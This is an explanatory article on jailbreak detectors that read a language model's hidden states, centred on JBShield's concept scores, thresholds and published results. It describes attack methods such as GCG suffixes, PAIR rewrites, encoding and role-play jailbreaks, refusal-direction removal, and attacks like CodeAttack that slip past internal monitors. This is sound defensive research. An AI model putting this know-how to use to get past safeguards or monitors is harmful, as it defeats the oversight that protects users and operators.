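# Detecting jailbreak prompts from a language model's hidden states: single-layer concept scores and multi-layer profiles

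## What does it mean to look for a jailbreak inside a model?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak detectors try to catch such prompts, ideally before the model starts to answer. Many use a separate classifier to label the text of the prompt safe or unsafe. Others use the numbers that the model itself computes while it processes the prompt.

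One kind of internal detector scores how strongly a chosen layer expresses a concept such as "toxic" and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Another takes readings at several layers and checks whether, taken together, they look like those from an ordinary prompt. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, argue that consistency across many layers is a more reliable basis for detection than similarity to a concept at one layer. They may be right, but their detector differs from the one they set out to replace in more than the number of layers, so isolating the contribution of the extra layers takes some work.

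### Harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts

A prompt such as "How do I repot a fern?" is harmless. A harmful prompt is a plainly worded request for something dangerous, such as "Explain how to build a bomb", which a well-trained model will usually refuse. A jailbreak prompt contains the same dangerous request, disguised or altered so that the model complies.

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the disguises into five types. People write some by hand and share them on social media. Automated methods such as PAIR have one language model rewrite a request until another model complies, often within about 20 attempts. Puzzler, an indirect method, gives the target model only clues to what the attacker wants. Encoding attacks translate the request into Zulu, or into Base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a suffix to the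 harmful request, and this suffix need not resemble language. GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for pieces of the suffix, then keeps whichever replacement most raises the probability of an answer that starts "Sure, here is".

One reason to monitor a model's hidden states is that the model has to compute them anyway to answer. A monitor that uses them therefore adds almost no computation and can finish before the reply begins, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. The more interesting reason is the hope that hidden states reveal harm that the wording conceals. A harmful request encoded in Base64 contains no alarming words, but a model that can answer it must in some sense have decoded it. The evidence is mixed, and weighing it requires some terminology.

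### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A 200-token prompt therefore produces 6,400 hidden states, or about 26 million numbers, which a detector has to reduce to a single decision about whether to raise an alarm.

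Most detectors discard nearly all of these hidden states and keep only those from the end of the prompt. In these models, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones but not back, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues use it to represent the entire input.

"Last token" can mean two things, though, because chat software wraps the user's text in a template, a fixed string of tokens that closes the user's turn and opens the model's. A detector can read the last token of the user's instruction, the earliest point at which the model has the full request, or the last token of the template, from which the model produces the first token of its reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states at the last instruction token clustered by whether the request was harmful, even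 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 models from four developers. They took pairs of models and selected the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. The two models' harm scores should differ on these prompts if each score reflects its model's coming decision, but not if it reflects something about the request. They measured the difference with a statistic that is 0 when the two scores are interchangeable. It was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with 0.45 for a score built directly from the probability that the reply opens with a refusal phrase. A detector that uses the template token therefore measures, to a fair extent, the model's decision to refuse, which is a problem when the attack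 works by changing that decision.

### Directions, projections and cosine similarity

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096, so that each prompt was a dot on graph paper. Say the dots for harmless prompts gather around (2, 1) and those for harmful prompts around (5, 5). An arrow from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful one goes 3 to the right and 4 up. Because it points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, one can call it a concept direction for harm. Its length is 5, and dividing both of its numbers by 5 gives an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

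A new prompt is at (4, 2). To find how far it lies along the harm direction, (0.6, 0.8), we multiply matching coordinates and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. This number is the prompt's projection onto the direction. The harmless centre projects to 2 and the harmful centre to 7, so the new prompt is two fifths of the way from the harmless centre to the harmful one, measured along this direction.

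Cosine similarity discards length and keeps only the angle. Draw an arrow from the corner of the sheet, the point (0, 0), to the dot, and compare it with the concept direction:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $r$ is the direction, $h \cdot r$ is the multiply-and-add sum, and the bars denote length. The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. It is 0.89 for both the new prompt and the harmless centre, because (2, 1) and (4, 2) lie on one line through the corner. The cosine therefore fails to separate the two dots, although the projection does separate them. Some detectors subtract a reference point, such as the harmless centre, before they take the cosine, which changes the result again. The number for how strongly a prompt expresses harm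 therefore depends on the method the designer picks. Whatever the method, that number is called a concept score.

The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 coordinates, but the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction needs an argument. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Zhang and colleagues build on it explicitly. The evidence for it is that people have found usable directions for truthfulness, sentiment, instruction-following and other things. But a direction's name only describes the contrast the researchers had in mind. The subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two groups of prompts, so if the harmful examples happen to be shorter, or mostly begin with "how to", the "harm" direction includes that difference too.

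### The refusal direction

The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state at the same layer and token position each time, average within each set, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

This is the arrow between the two centres on the graph paper. It needs no training and, usefully for a defender, no examples of jailbreaks. It also needs little data. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how jailbreaks affect such directions, used 300 prompts of each kind, and others have used as few as 32.

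In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this subtraction to study 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that strongly affects whether the model refuses, and much of the later work builds on this finding. To remove the direction while a model was running, they subtracted from each hidden state $h$ its projection onto the unit-length direction $\hat r$, which gives $h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$. In the graph-paper example, this moves the harmless and harmful centres to the same point, (0.8, −0.6). With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers instead pushed hidden states along $\hat r$, the models began to refuse harmless requests.

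A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can pick up information that the model never uses. The interventions show more than a correlation because changing the direction changed the model's behaviour. According to Derya and Sunar, the 2024 paper also showed that GCG suffixes succeed by suppressing this same direction as the prompt passes through the model. This suggests that a detector could look for prompts that contain a harmful request but whose hidden states align unusually little with the refusal direction.

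Later work suggests that the refusal direction is useful for controlling and summarizing refusal, but is probably not the whole mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of non-compliance, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond a model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct; two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, but the style of the refusal changed. Removing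 the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that restoring any single safety feature that a jailbreak had suppressed rarely brought refusal back.

It is also unclear whether the refusal direction measures harm. The same subtraction gives a different direction at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues tested both directions by adding a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model along the instruction-token direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", although the same push made the model refuse the instruction when the question was absent. They call the instruction-token direction the harmfulness direction, which seems fair.

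Chua and colleagues measured three successful jailbreak methods along the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which tells the model to play an unrestricted persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Requests rewritten by PAIR scored low on harmfulness, while refusal was still active. CodeAttack, which hides the request inside programming code, suppressed both signals, and its prompts scored close to harmless ones. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), however, reports that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, keep a harm signal that attacks fail to erase. Hidden states therefore register concealed harm for some attacks and in some parts of the model. A detector that checked only the harmfulness and refusal directions before the reply began would have very little evidence of an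 attack like CodeAttack.

A monitor that reads a model's hidden states can do worse than one that reads only the text. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao's group built on the harmfulness signal, on reworded prompts. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked the prompts by harm better than Latent Guard did in all 15 models.

### Measuring a detector

A detector usually computes a score for each prompt and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Designers set the threshold, along with the directions and averages, using a calibration set of labelled prompts. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate prompts it flags.

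Papers differ on what "legitimate" covers. Derya and Sunar count harmful prompts that contain no jailbreak as legitimate, as well as harmless ones, because their detector targets jailbreaks and the model can refuse a plain harmful request by itself. Latent Guard is meant to flag anything harmful. So false positive rates from different papers can measure different mistakes.

Because the threshold is adjustable, researchers prefer a measure that doesn't depend on it. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random jailbreak prompt above a random legitimate one. For example, if three jailbreaks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three legitimate prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the jailbreak scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the maximum of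 1 means that every jailbreak scores above every legitimate prompt.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. If a detector scores a tenth of legitimate prompts above every jailbreak and ranks all other pairs correctly, its AUROC is 0.90. Yet at a false positive rate of 5% it catches no jailbreaks, because the prompts with the highest scores are all legitimate. Another detector, which scores four fifths of jailbreaks above every legitimate prompt and does no better than chance on the rest, also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches 80% of jailbreaks with no false positives. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read model internals, recommends reporting the detection rate for each family of attacks at a strict limit on false positives, and checking that limit on realistic traffic.

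The rarer jailbreaks are, the stricter the limit on the false positive rate has to be. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, and runs a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. The detector catches 950 jailbreaks but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 legitimate prompts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, there would be only 999 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be correct.

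*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for defences against deception. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of honest interactions is correct in 47.6% of its interventions. If attacks are ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep that share about the same. A detector's AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are, so it does not reflect this effect. Whether a low share of correct alarms matters depends on what an alarm does. A service could perhaps tolerate 2% if an alarm sends the prompt to a second, slower check, but not if it blocks the user.

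Attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer without being stopped, is the measure closest to what a defender cares about. To succeed, an attacker has to get past both the model's own training and the detector. Attack success rate can give a very different picture from detection rate, because many jailbreak prompts fail even without a detector. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak wrappers and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a harmful answer to 27. They then applied a filter based on the model's attention patterns, with a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. The filter stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway and 14.8% of those that had worked. It flagged 35 of the 100 prompts but reduced the number of successful attacks only from 27 to 23. The other internal signals they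 tried showed the same pattern.

### Four choices

Designing any detector that works on hidden states requires choosing which layers and tokens to read, what to measure there, and what rule turns the measurements into an alarm.

The choice of layer matters because some layers carry more information about harm than others. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a separate harmfulness probe at each layer of a model, and accuracy ranged from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. Chua and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and clearly separate in the late layers. A score taken in the middle of that model therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal, while the two can be distinguished near the end.

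The choice of token can matter just as much. When Mishra and colleagues switched Latent Guard from reading the last instruction token to reading the last template token and changed nothing else, the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 23% to 44% with the same number of false alarms. Most of the gain came from a more accurate measure of the model's tendency to refuse.

A detector can measure a projection, a cosine similarity, the cosine of a difference from some reference, or the output of a probe. It can then apply a single threshold to one number or use a more elaborate rule. Latent Guard compares each hidden state with the average harmful and average harmless ones, averages the result over every layer, and flags the prompt if that average is above zero. Although it reads every layer, it produces a single score, so a high value at one layer can cancel a low value at another. A detector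 that uses a layer profile instead keeps the scores from different layers, and sometimes different tokens, as a list and evaluates the list as a whole.

The two detectors in Derya and Sunar's comparison differ on all four choices. JBShield scores a prompt for two concepts, "toxic" and "jailbreak", reading each from one layer at the last token, and flags the prompt only if both scores are high enough. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, takes 15 cosine similarities with the refusal direction across several layers and tokens. It flags a prompt if this profile is too far from those of legitimate prompts by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the readings normally vary together. If it does better, the additional layers are one of several possible explanations.

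## How is a single concept score turned into an alarm?

JBShield is a detector that reads one layer per concept and compares the result with a threshold. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, who presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, built it on two claims about why jailbreaks work. They argue that when an attacker disguises a harmful request, the model's hidden states still contain a signal of the harm, which they call the toxic concept. They also argue that the disguise adds a second signal, the jailbreak concept, which makes the model more likely to comply. On this account, a jailbreak works because the second signal outweighs the first, so a detector should look for prompts that produce both.

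### Evidence for the two concepts

Zhang and colleagues collected prompts from nine kinds of attack on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each attack, they computed two directions, one along which its prompts differ from harmless prompts and one along which they differ from plainly harmful ones. To interpret these directions, they translated each one into words. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix $W$, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, to score how well each token would fit next. The researchers multiplied each direction $v$ by the same matrix, $W^\top v$, to see which tokens it favours.

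These are the first three readable tokens they list for each group of prompts at layer 24 of Mistral-7B:

| Prompts | Compared with harmless prompts (toxic concept) | Compared with harmful prompts (jailbreak concept) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | caution, warning, disclaimer | |
| GCG | caution, warning, disclaimer | CHANT, Subject, plaat |
| PAIR | caution, warning, disclaimer | yes, sure, Sure |
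| DrAttack | caution, sorry, unfortunately | sure, Sure, response |
| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution | character, protagon, persona |
| SAA | sure, Sure, sorry | sure, Sure, mystery |
| Prompts shared on social media | understood, received, Received | understood, Hello, received |
| Zulu | translate, sorry, transl | CHANT, translate, IMIT |
| Base64 | decode, base, received | decode, interpretation, received |
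| Puzzler | bekan, implement, pdata | bekan, occas, CHANT |

The toxic tokens for GCG and PAIR match those for plain harmful requests, as expected if the disguise leaves the harm signal in place. The jailbreak column for PAIR includes "sure" and "yes", which are plausible signs of compliance. These tokens also appear, in part, in the jailbreak column for DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces and has the model reassemble them.

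Several rows fit poorly. The toxic tokens for SAA, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search, start with "sure", which is supposed to mark the jailbreak concept. The toxic tokens for the social-media prompts have no obvious connection with harm. Puzzler's tokens are mostly unintelligible in both columns, possibly because of noise, since the dataset contains only 50 Puzzler prompts, against 850 for most attacks. But GCG's jailbreak tokens make no more sense, even though GCG has 850 prompts and optimises for a reply that begins "Sure, here is".

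In six of the nine attack rows the two columns share a token. Some overlap is inevitable if we think of each direction as a difference between group averages:

$$\text{jailbreak} - \text{harmless} = (\text{jailbreak} - \text{harmful}) + (\text{harmful} - \text{harmless})$$

The comparison with harmless prompts therefore reflects the disguise as well as the harm. If the disguise changes the hidden state a lot, as role-play or Base64 presumably does, words related to the disguise can displace the warnings from the toxic list. So an unhelpful list is weak evidence that the harm signal is gone.

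The words may also reflect the coming reply more than any recognition of harm, because the model uses the matrix $W$ to predict the next token. On Llama2-7B, the toxic tokens for plain harmful requests are "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", which is how a refusal starts. On Llama3-8B they include "Illegal" and "legality", which are closer to a judgement about the request. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers often called the same harmful-minus-harmless difference the refusal direction. That name may be more accurate than "toxic", at least on Llama2-7B.

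Stronger evidence for the jailbreak concept comes from an experiment that changed hidden states and observed the effect on the model's answers. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) computed a vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference between requests with and without it. They then reran jailbreaks that had worked, subtracting one type's vector from the model's hidden states. On all four models they tested, fewer than 14% of these jailbreaks still worked on average, whichever vector they subtracted. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% working. When they instead added the vectors to plain harmful requests, between 27% and 93% succeeded, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. So some directions seem to favour compliance, and quite different jailbreaks share part of them.

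In the same study, Ball and colleagues measured how closely the hidden state at the end of the instruction aligned with a harmfulness direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered this alignment in most of the models, which complicates the claim about the toxic concept. The size of the drop did not predict success. For example, a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" lowered the alignment relatively little in Qwen 14B but worked on 97% of requests. Chua and colleagues also found a suppressed harm signal for PAIR, but it returned strongly once the model was writing its harmful answer, which is too late for a detector that reads only the prompt.

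These results are compatible with JBShield if the harm signal is weaker in jailbreak prompts but not absent. To be detected, a jailbreak must look more toxic than nearly all harmless requests, but it can look less toxic than a plain harmful one. This argument fails for CodeAttack, which suppresses both signals and was not among the nine attacks used to develop and test JBShield.

### Choosing a layer and finding the direction

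JBShield's calibration set for each attack contains 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreak prompts made with that attack. The first task is to choose a layer for each concept. For the toxic concept, the procedure pairs harmful prompts $x_i$ with harmless prompts $y_i$ and computes their average cosine similarity at every layer $\ell$:

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h_\ell(x_i),\, h_\ell(y_i)\big)$$

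Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $N$ is 30. The layer with the lowest average is the toxic layer. The same calculation with jailbreak and harmful prompts gives the jailbreak layer, which can differ from the toxic layer. JBShield can therefore read two layers for one prompt, but it never compares the same concept across layers. Derya and Sunar note that the jailbreak layer and direction are specific to each family of attacks, whereas the toxic layer and direction come from harmful and harmless prompts alone.

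The rule selects the least similar layer because the difference between the groups should be clearest there. This is sensible but not guaranteed, because the formula doesn't include the similarity of prompts within each group. Suppose that at one layer every pair of prompts has a cosine similarity of 0.5, whichever groups they come from. At another layer, prompts from the same group have a similarity of 0.95 and prompts from different groups 0.7. The second layer separates the groups much better, but the rule selects the first because 0.5 is lower than 0.7.

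With the toxic layer fixed, JBShield subtracts the harmless hidden state from the harmful one in each pair:

$$d_i = h(x_i) - h(y_i)$$

It stacks these differences as the rows of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a table of numbers. JBShield keeps only the top right singular vector. This is the unit-length vector $v$ that makes the sum of squared projections as large as possible:

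$$v = \underset{\lVert v\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i\cdot v)^2$$

For example, three differences might be (3, 1), (4, 0) and (3, −1). Their squared projections onto (1, 0) add up to 9 + 16 + 9 = 34, and those onto (0, 1) add up to 2. No direction gives a sum above 34, so the concept direction is (1, 0). The average of the three differences also points along (1, 0), so the difference-of-means method gives the same direction.

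The two methods can disagree when the differences are widely scattered. If they are (1, 5), (1, 0) and (1, −5), the average still points along (1, 0), but the sums of squares are now 3 for (1, 0) and 50 for (0, 1). Singular value decomposition therefore returns (0, 1), a direction along which the two groups do not differ on average. JBShield's toxic direction will be close to the refusal direction computed at the same layer when the gap between the groups is large compared with the scatter. Otherwise, it may mostly describe something else.

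How the prompts are paired affects the scatter. Ideally, the two prompts in a pair would differ only in the concept of interest. Zhang and colleagues say this is hard to achieve with real datasets, so they pair prompts at random and rely on the detector's test results to show that this is good enough. Random pairing leaves the average difference unchanged, but each difference also includes whatever else separates the two prompts, such as their topics. Ball's group avoided much of this unrelated variation by comparing each jailbreak with the plain version of the same request.

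The vectors $v$ and $-v$ give the same sum of squares, so the decomposition doesn't determine the sign of $v$. An implementation has to choose it, for instance by taking the sign that gives harmful prompts the higher scores. The same procedure produces the jailbreak direction, with jailbreak prompts in place of the harmful ones and harmful prompts in place of the harmless ones.

### Scoring a new prompt

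To score a new prompt for the toxic concept, JBShield takes its last-token hidden state at the toxic layer, subtracts the mean of the harmless calibration prompts, and computes the cosine between the result and the toxic direction:

$$s_t(x) = \cos\big(h(x)-m_{\text{harmless}},\; v_t\big) = \frac{\big(h(x)-m_{\text{harmless}}\big)\cdot v_t}{\lVert h(x)-m_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

The second form holds because $v_t$ has length one. For the jailbreak score $s_j$, JBShield uses the jailbreak layer and direction and subtracts the mean of the *harmful* prompts, so the score reflects how a prompt differs from an ordinary harmful request.

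In the original description, the scoring step applies singular value decomposition to the new prompt's difference and then compares two "subspaces". Because the difference is a matrix with a single row, the decomposition only scales that row to length one, apart from the choice of sign. Derya and Sunar write the step as a division by length. The cosine formula already includes this division, so the decomposition adds nothing to the score.

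Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). A prompt at (4, 2) differs from the mean by (3, 1), which has length $\sqrt{10}$, so its toxic score is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. A prompt at (2, 4) differs from the mean by (1, 3), so its score is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. The second prompt scores lower because most of its difference from the mean is perpendicular to the toxic direction.

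Subtracting the mean matters because the hidden states (4, 2) and (2, 4) would be equally similar to the harmless mean, (1, 1), if they were compared with it directly. Zhang's group tested a detector that compared raw hidden states with the average harmless and harmful ones. Its average F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.62, compared with 0.94 for JBShield.

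A prompt at (1.03, 1.01) is almost exactly at the harmless mean, but its difference from the mean, (0.03, 0.01), points the same way as (3, 1), so it also scores 0.95. A cosine ignores length, so the score doesn't depend on how far a prompt lies from the mean. A projection would give 3 for the prompt at (4, 2) and 0.03 for the one at (1.03, 1.01).

This failure is probably rarer in a real model than the toy case suggests. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and harmless prompts differ in many ways, such as topic, length and style, so few of them will be very close to the mean. Their differences from the mean also point in many directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The differences between real prompts aren't random, so their scores will be more spread out, but the geometry helps explain why a cosine can work.

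A prompt's toxic score can also fall while its harm signal stays just as strong. If a prompt moves from (4, 2) to (4, 10), its projection onto the toxic direction is still 3, but its toxic score falls from 0.95 to 0.32 because the projection is now a smaller part of the prompt's total distance from the harmless mean. Long role-play instructions or an unusual format could have this effect on a jailbreak prompt.

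### From scores to an alarm

JBShield sets each threshold with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. For the toxic threshold, J is the share of harmful calibration prompts that score at or above the threshold minus the share of harmless ones that do:

$$J(T) = P(s_t \ge T \mid \text{harmful}) - P(s_t \ge T \mid \text{harmless})$$

JBShield uses the threshold with the highest J, which is the fraction of harmful prompts caught minus the fraction of harmless prompts flagged. A J of 1 means the threshold separates the groups perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. Suppose five harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and five harmless ones score 0.75, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. JBShield would use a threshold of 0.5, which catches all the harmful prompts and flags one harmless one, so J is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 avoids the false positive but catches only two harmful prompts,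 so J falls to 0.4.

Youden's J gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, which is questionable when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 jailbreaks among 1,000,000 prompts, one more point of detection catches 10 more jailbreaks, while one more point of false positives adds 9,990 false alarms. A designer concerned about false alarms could set the false positive rate first and accept the resulting detection rate.

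The small calibration set adds uncertainty. With only 30 harmless prompts, each misclassified prompt changes the measured false positive rate by 3.3 percentage points. Even if none of 30 new prompts crossed the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be almost 10%. JBShield has also already used the calibration prompts to compute the means and directions, which tends to make the groups look better separated than they will be on new prompts. In the notes to their published code, Zhang and colleagues warn that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts, though they say the overall pattern is stable. The conference's reviewers reproduced the paper's results.

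JBShield sets the jailbreak threshold in the same way, using jailbreak and harmful prompts. It then flags a new prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds:

$$\text{flag } x \quad\text{if}\quad s_t(x)\ge T_t \;\text{ and }\; s_j(x)\ge T_j$$

A plain request for bomb-making instructions should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield leaves it for the model to refuse. A harmless request to play a pirate might resemble a jailbreak in form, but its toxic score should be low. Because JBShield raises an alarm only when both scores are high, its false positive rate can't be higher than that of either threshold alone, but it misses a jailbreak if either score is too low.

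The two scores are not equally good at keeping harmless prompts from triggering the alarm. The jailbreak threshold is set by comparing jailbreak prompts with harmful ones, so the calibration never checks how harmless prompts score. They may well score high. If jailbreaks weaken the harm signal, as Ball's results suggest, the jailbreak direction points partly away from harmful prompts and towards harmless ones. A harmless prompt could then get a high jailbreak score simply because it isn't harmful. The toxic threshold may therefore prevent most of the false alarms on harmless prompts.

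After an alarm, a component called JBShield-M can change the hidden states so that the model writes its own safe answer instead of returning a fixed refusal message. It adds a multiple of the toxic direction at the toxic layer and subtracts a multiple of the jailbreak direction at the jailbreak layer. Each multiple is the difference between the average projections of the two relevant calibration groups. Derya and Sunar describe a slightly different trigger, in which each score activates its own change even when the other score is below its threshold.

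## What is the case for and against relying on such thresholds?

A detector like JBShield is attractive mainly because it requires no extra pass through the model and only about 90 labelled calibration prompts for each type of attack. Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, needed 13,997 training prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on Mistral-7B, a harmless prompt took an average of 0.0323 seconds with JBShield and 0.0327 seconds without any defence, so any added delay was too small to measure.

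The operator can also see both scores and how far each one passed its threshold, which helps explain each alarm. Someone reviewing complaints about blocked prompts could check whether one of the scores causes most of the mistakes, which a yes-or-no classifier would not reveal. The scores explain an alarm only if the concept names are accurate, though, and for several attacks the "toxic" direction favoured words with no obvious connection to harm.

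### Results on known attacks

Zhang's group tested JBShield on five open models and nine types of attack, using 32,600 jailbreak prompts and 850 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models. Each test used equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, none from the calibration set. The group reports a mean accuracy of 0.95 and a mean F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.62 and 0.75 for Llama Guard, the best of the five other detectors tested.

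With $P$ for the share of correct alarms, called precision, and $R$ for the detection rate, the formula for F1 is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a detector flags 90 of 100 jailbreaks and 10 of 100 harmless prompts, its precision, detection rate and F1 are all 0.9. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts and the same error rates, the detector would raise 100 false alarms, so precision would fall to 0.47 and F1 to 0.62.

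Averaging the published F1 figures over the five models gives this picture:

| Attack | JBShield, mean F1 | JBShield, lowest F1 | Llama Guard, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared on social media | 0.89 | 0.83 (Vicuna-7B) | 0.71 |
| GCG | 0.95 | 0.86 (Llama-2-7B) | 0.75 |
| SAA | 0.98 | 0.94 (Llama-2-7B) | 0.86 |
| AutoDAN | 0.98 | 0.97 (three models) | 0.74 |
| PAIR | 0.90 | 0.86 (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B) | 0.80 |
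| DrAttack | 0.94 | 0.80 (Mistral-7B) | 0.86 |
| Puzzler | 0.90 | 0.75 (Vicuna-13B) | 0.79 |
| Zulu | 0.97 | 0.91 (Llama-2-7B) | 0.59 |
| Base64 | 0.98 | 0.93 (Llama-2-7B) | 0.64 |

JBShield's lead is largest for Zulu and Base64, where a text classifier may be unable to interpret the request. The lead is much smaller for DrAttack and PAIR, and Llama Guard did better against DrAttack on Mistral-7B, with an F1 of 0.91. JBShield's lowest accuracy was 0.77, for PAIR on Llama-3-8B. This is unsurprising because PAIR produces fluent requests that scored low on harmfulness in Chua's measurements.

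The accuracy figures exaggerate the difference between the two detectors. On a test where half the prompts are harmless, a detector that flags nothing should have an accuracy of 0.50, but Zhang and colleagues list several such results as 0.00. For the rival detectors, "accuracy" therefore seems to mean the share of jailbreaks caught. Llama Guard's F1 figures imply that it caught 62% of jailbreaks and flagged no harmless prompts, which would make its accuracy in the usual sense 0.81.

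Some of JBShield's own figures have the same problem. On PAIR, its listed accuracy is 0.77 and its F1 is 0.86. But a detector with an ordinary accuracy of 0.77 can't have an F1 above about 0.81 on a balanced test, so the 0.77 is probably a detection rate too. The F1 figures are a safer comparison, and JBShield's are still clearly higher than Llama Guard's.

JBShield also rarely flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a dataset of such prompts, its false positive rate averaged 2% and was highest on Mistral-7B, at 6%. Many detectors struggle with alarming keywords. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, rates 20 detectors on several properties and credits only five, including JBShield and the one it proposes, with handling these prompts well.

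The results for JBShield-M, the component that changes hidden states after an alarm, suggest that the two directions have some effect on behaviour. It reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate was 12% when Zhang's group left out the change along the toxic direction, and 13% when they left out the one along the jailbreak direction. The defence was weakest on Mistral-7B, where 36% of GCG attacks and 24% of the social-media prompts still worked.

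### Knowing the attack in advance

In JBShield's main test, the 30 jailbreak prompts used for calibration came from the same attack as the jailbreak prompts it was tested on. A service doesn't know which attack, if any, an incoming prompt contains. Derya and Sunar point out that using JBShield requires this knowledge, because its jailbreak layer and direction are specific to each attack.

A service could run one version of JBShield for each of the nine attacks and flag a prompt if any version flagged it, but the false alarms would add up. If each version wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the versions can share a toxic threshold. The combined false positive rate could then approach, but not exceed, the share of harmless prompts that pass that threshold.

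Zhang's group tested JBShield on unfamiliar attacks by calibrating it on Mistral-7B with prompts from one attack and testing it on another. In most combinations, accuracy stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86. When the test attack was AutoDAN, Zulu or Base64, both scores stayed above 0.90 whichever attack supplied the calibration prompts. This is good evidence that JBShield's detection generalises beyond the attack used to calibrate it.

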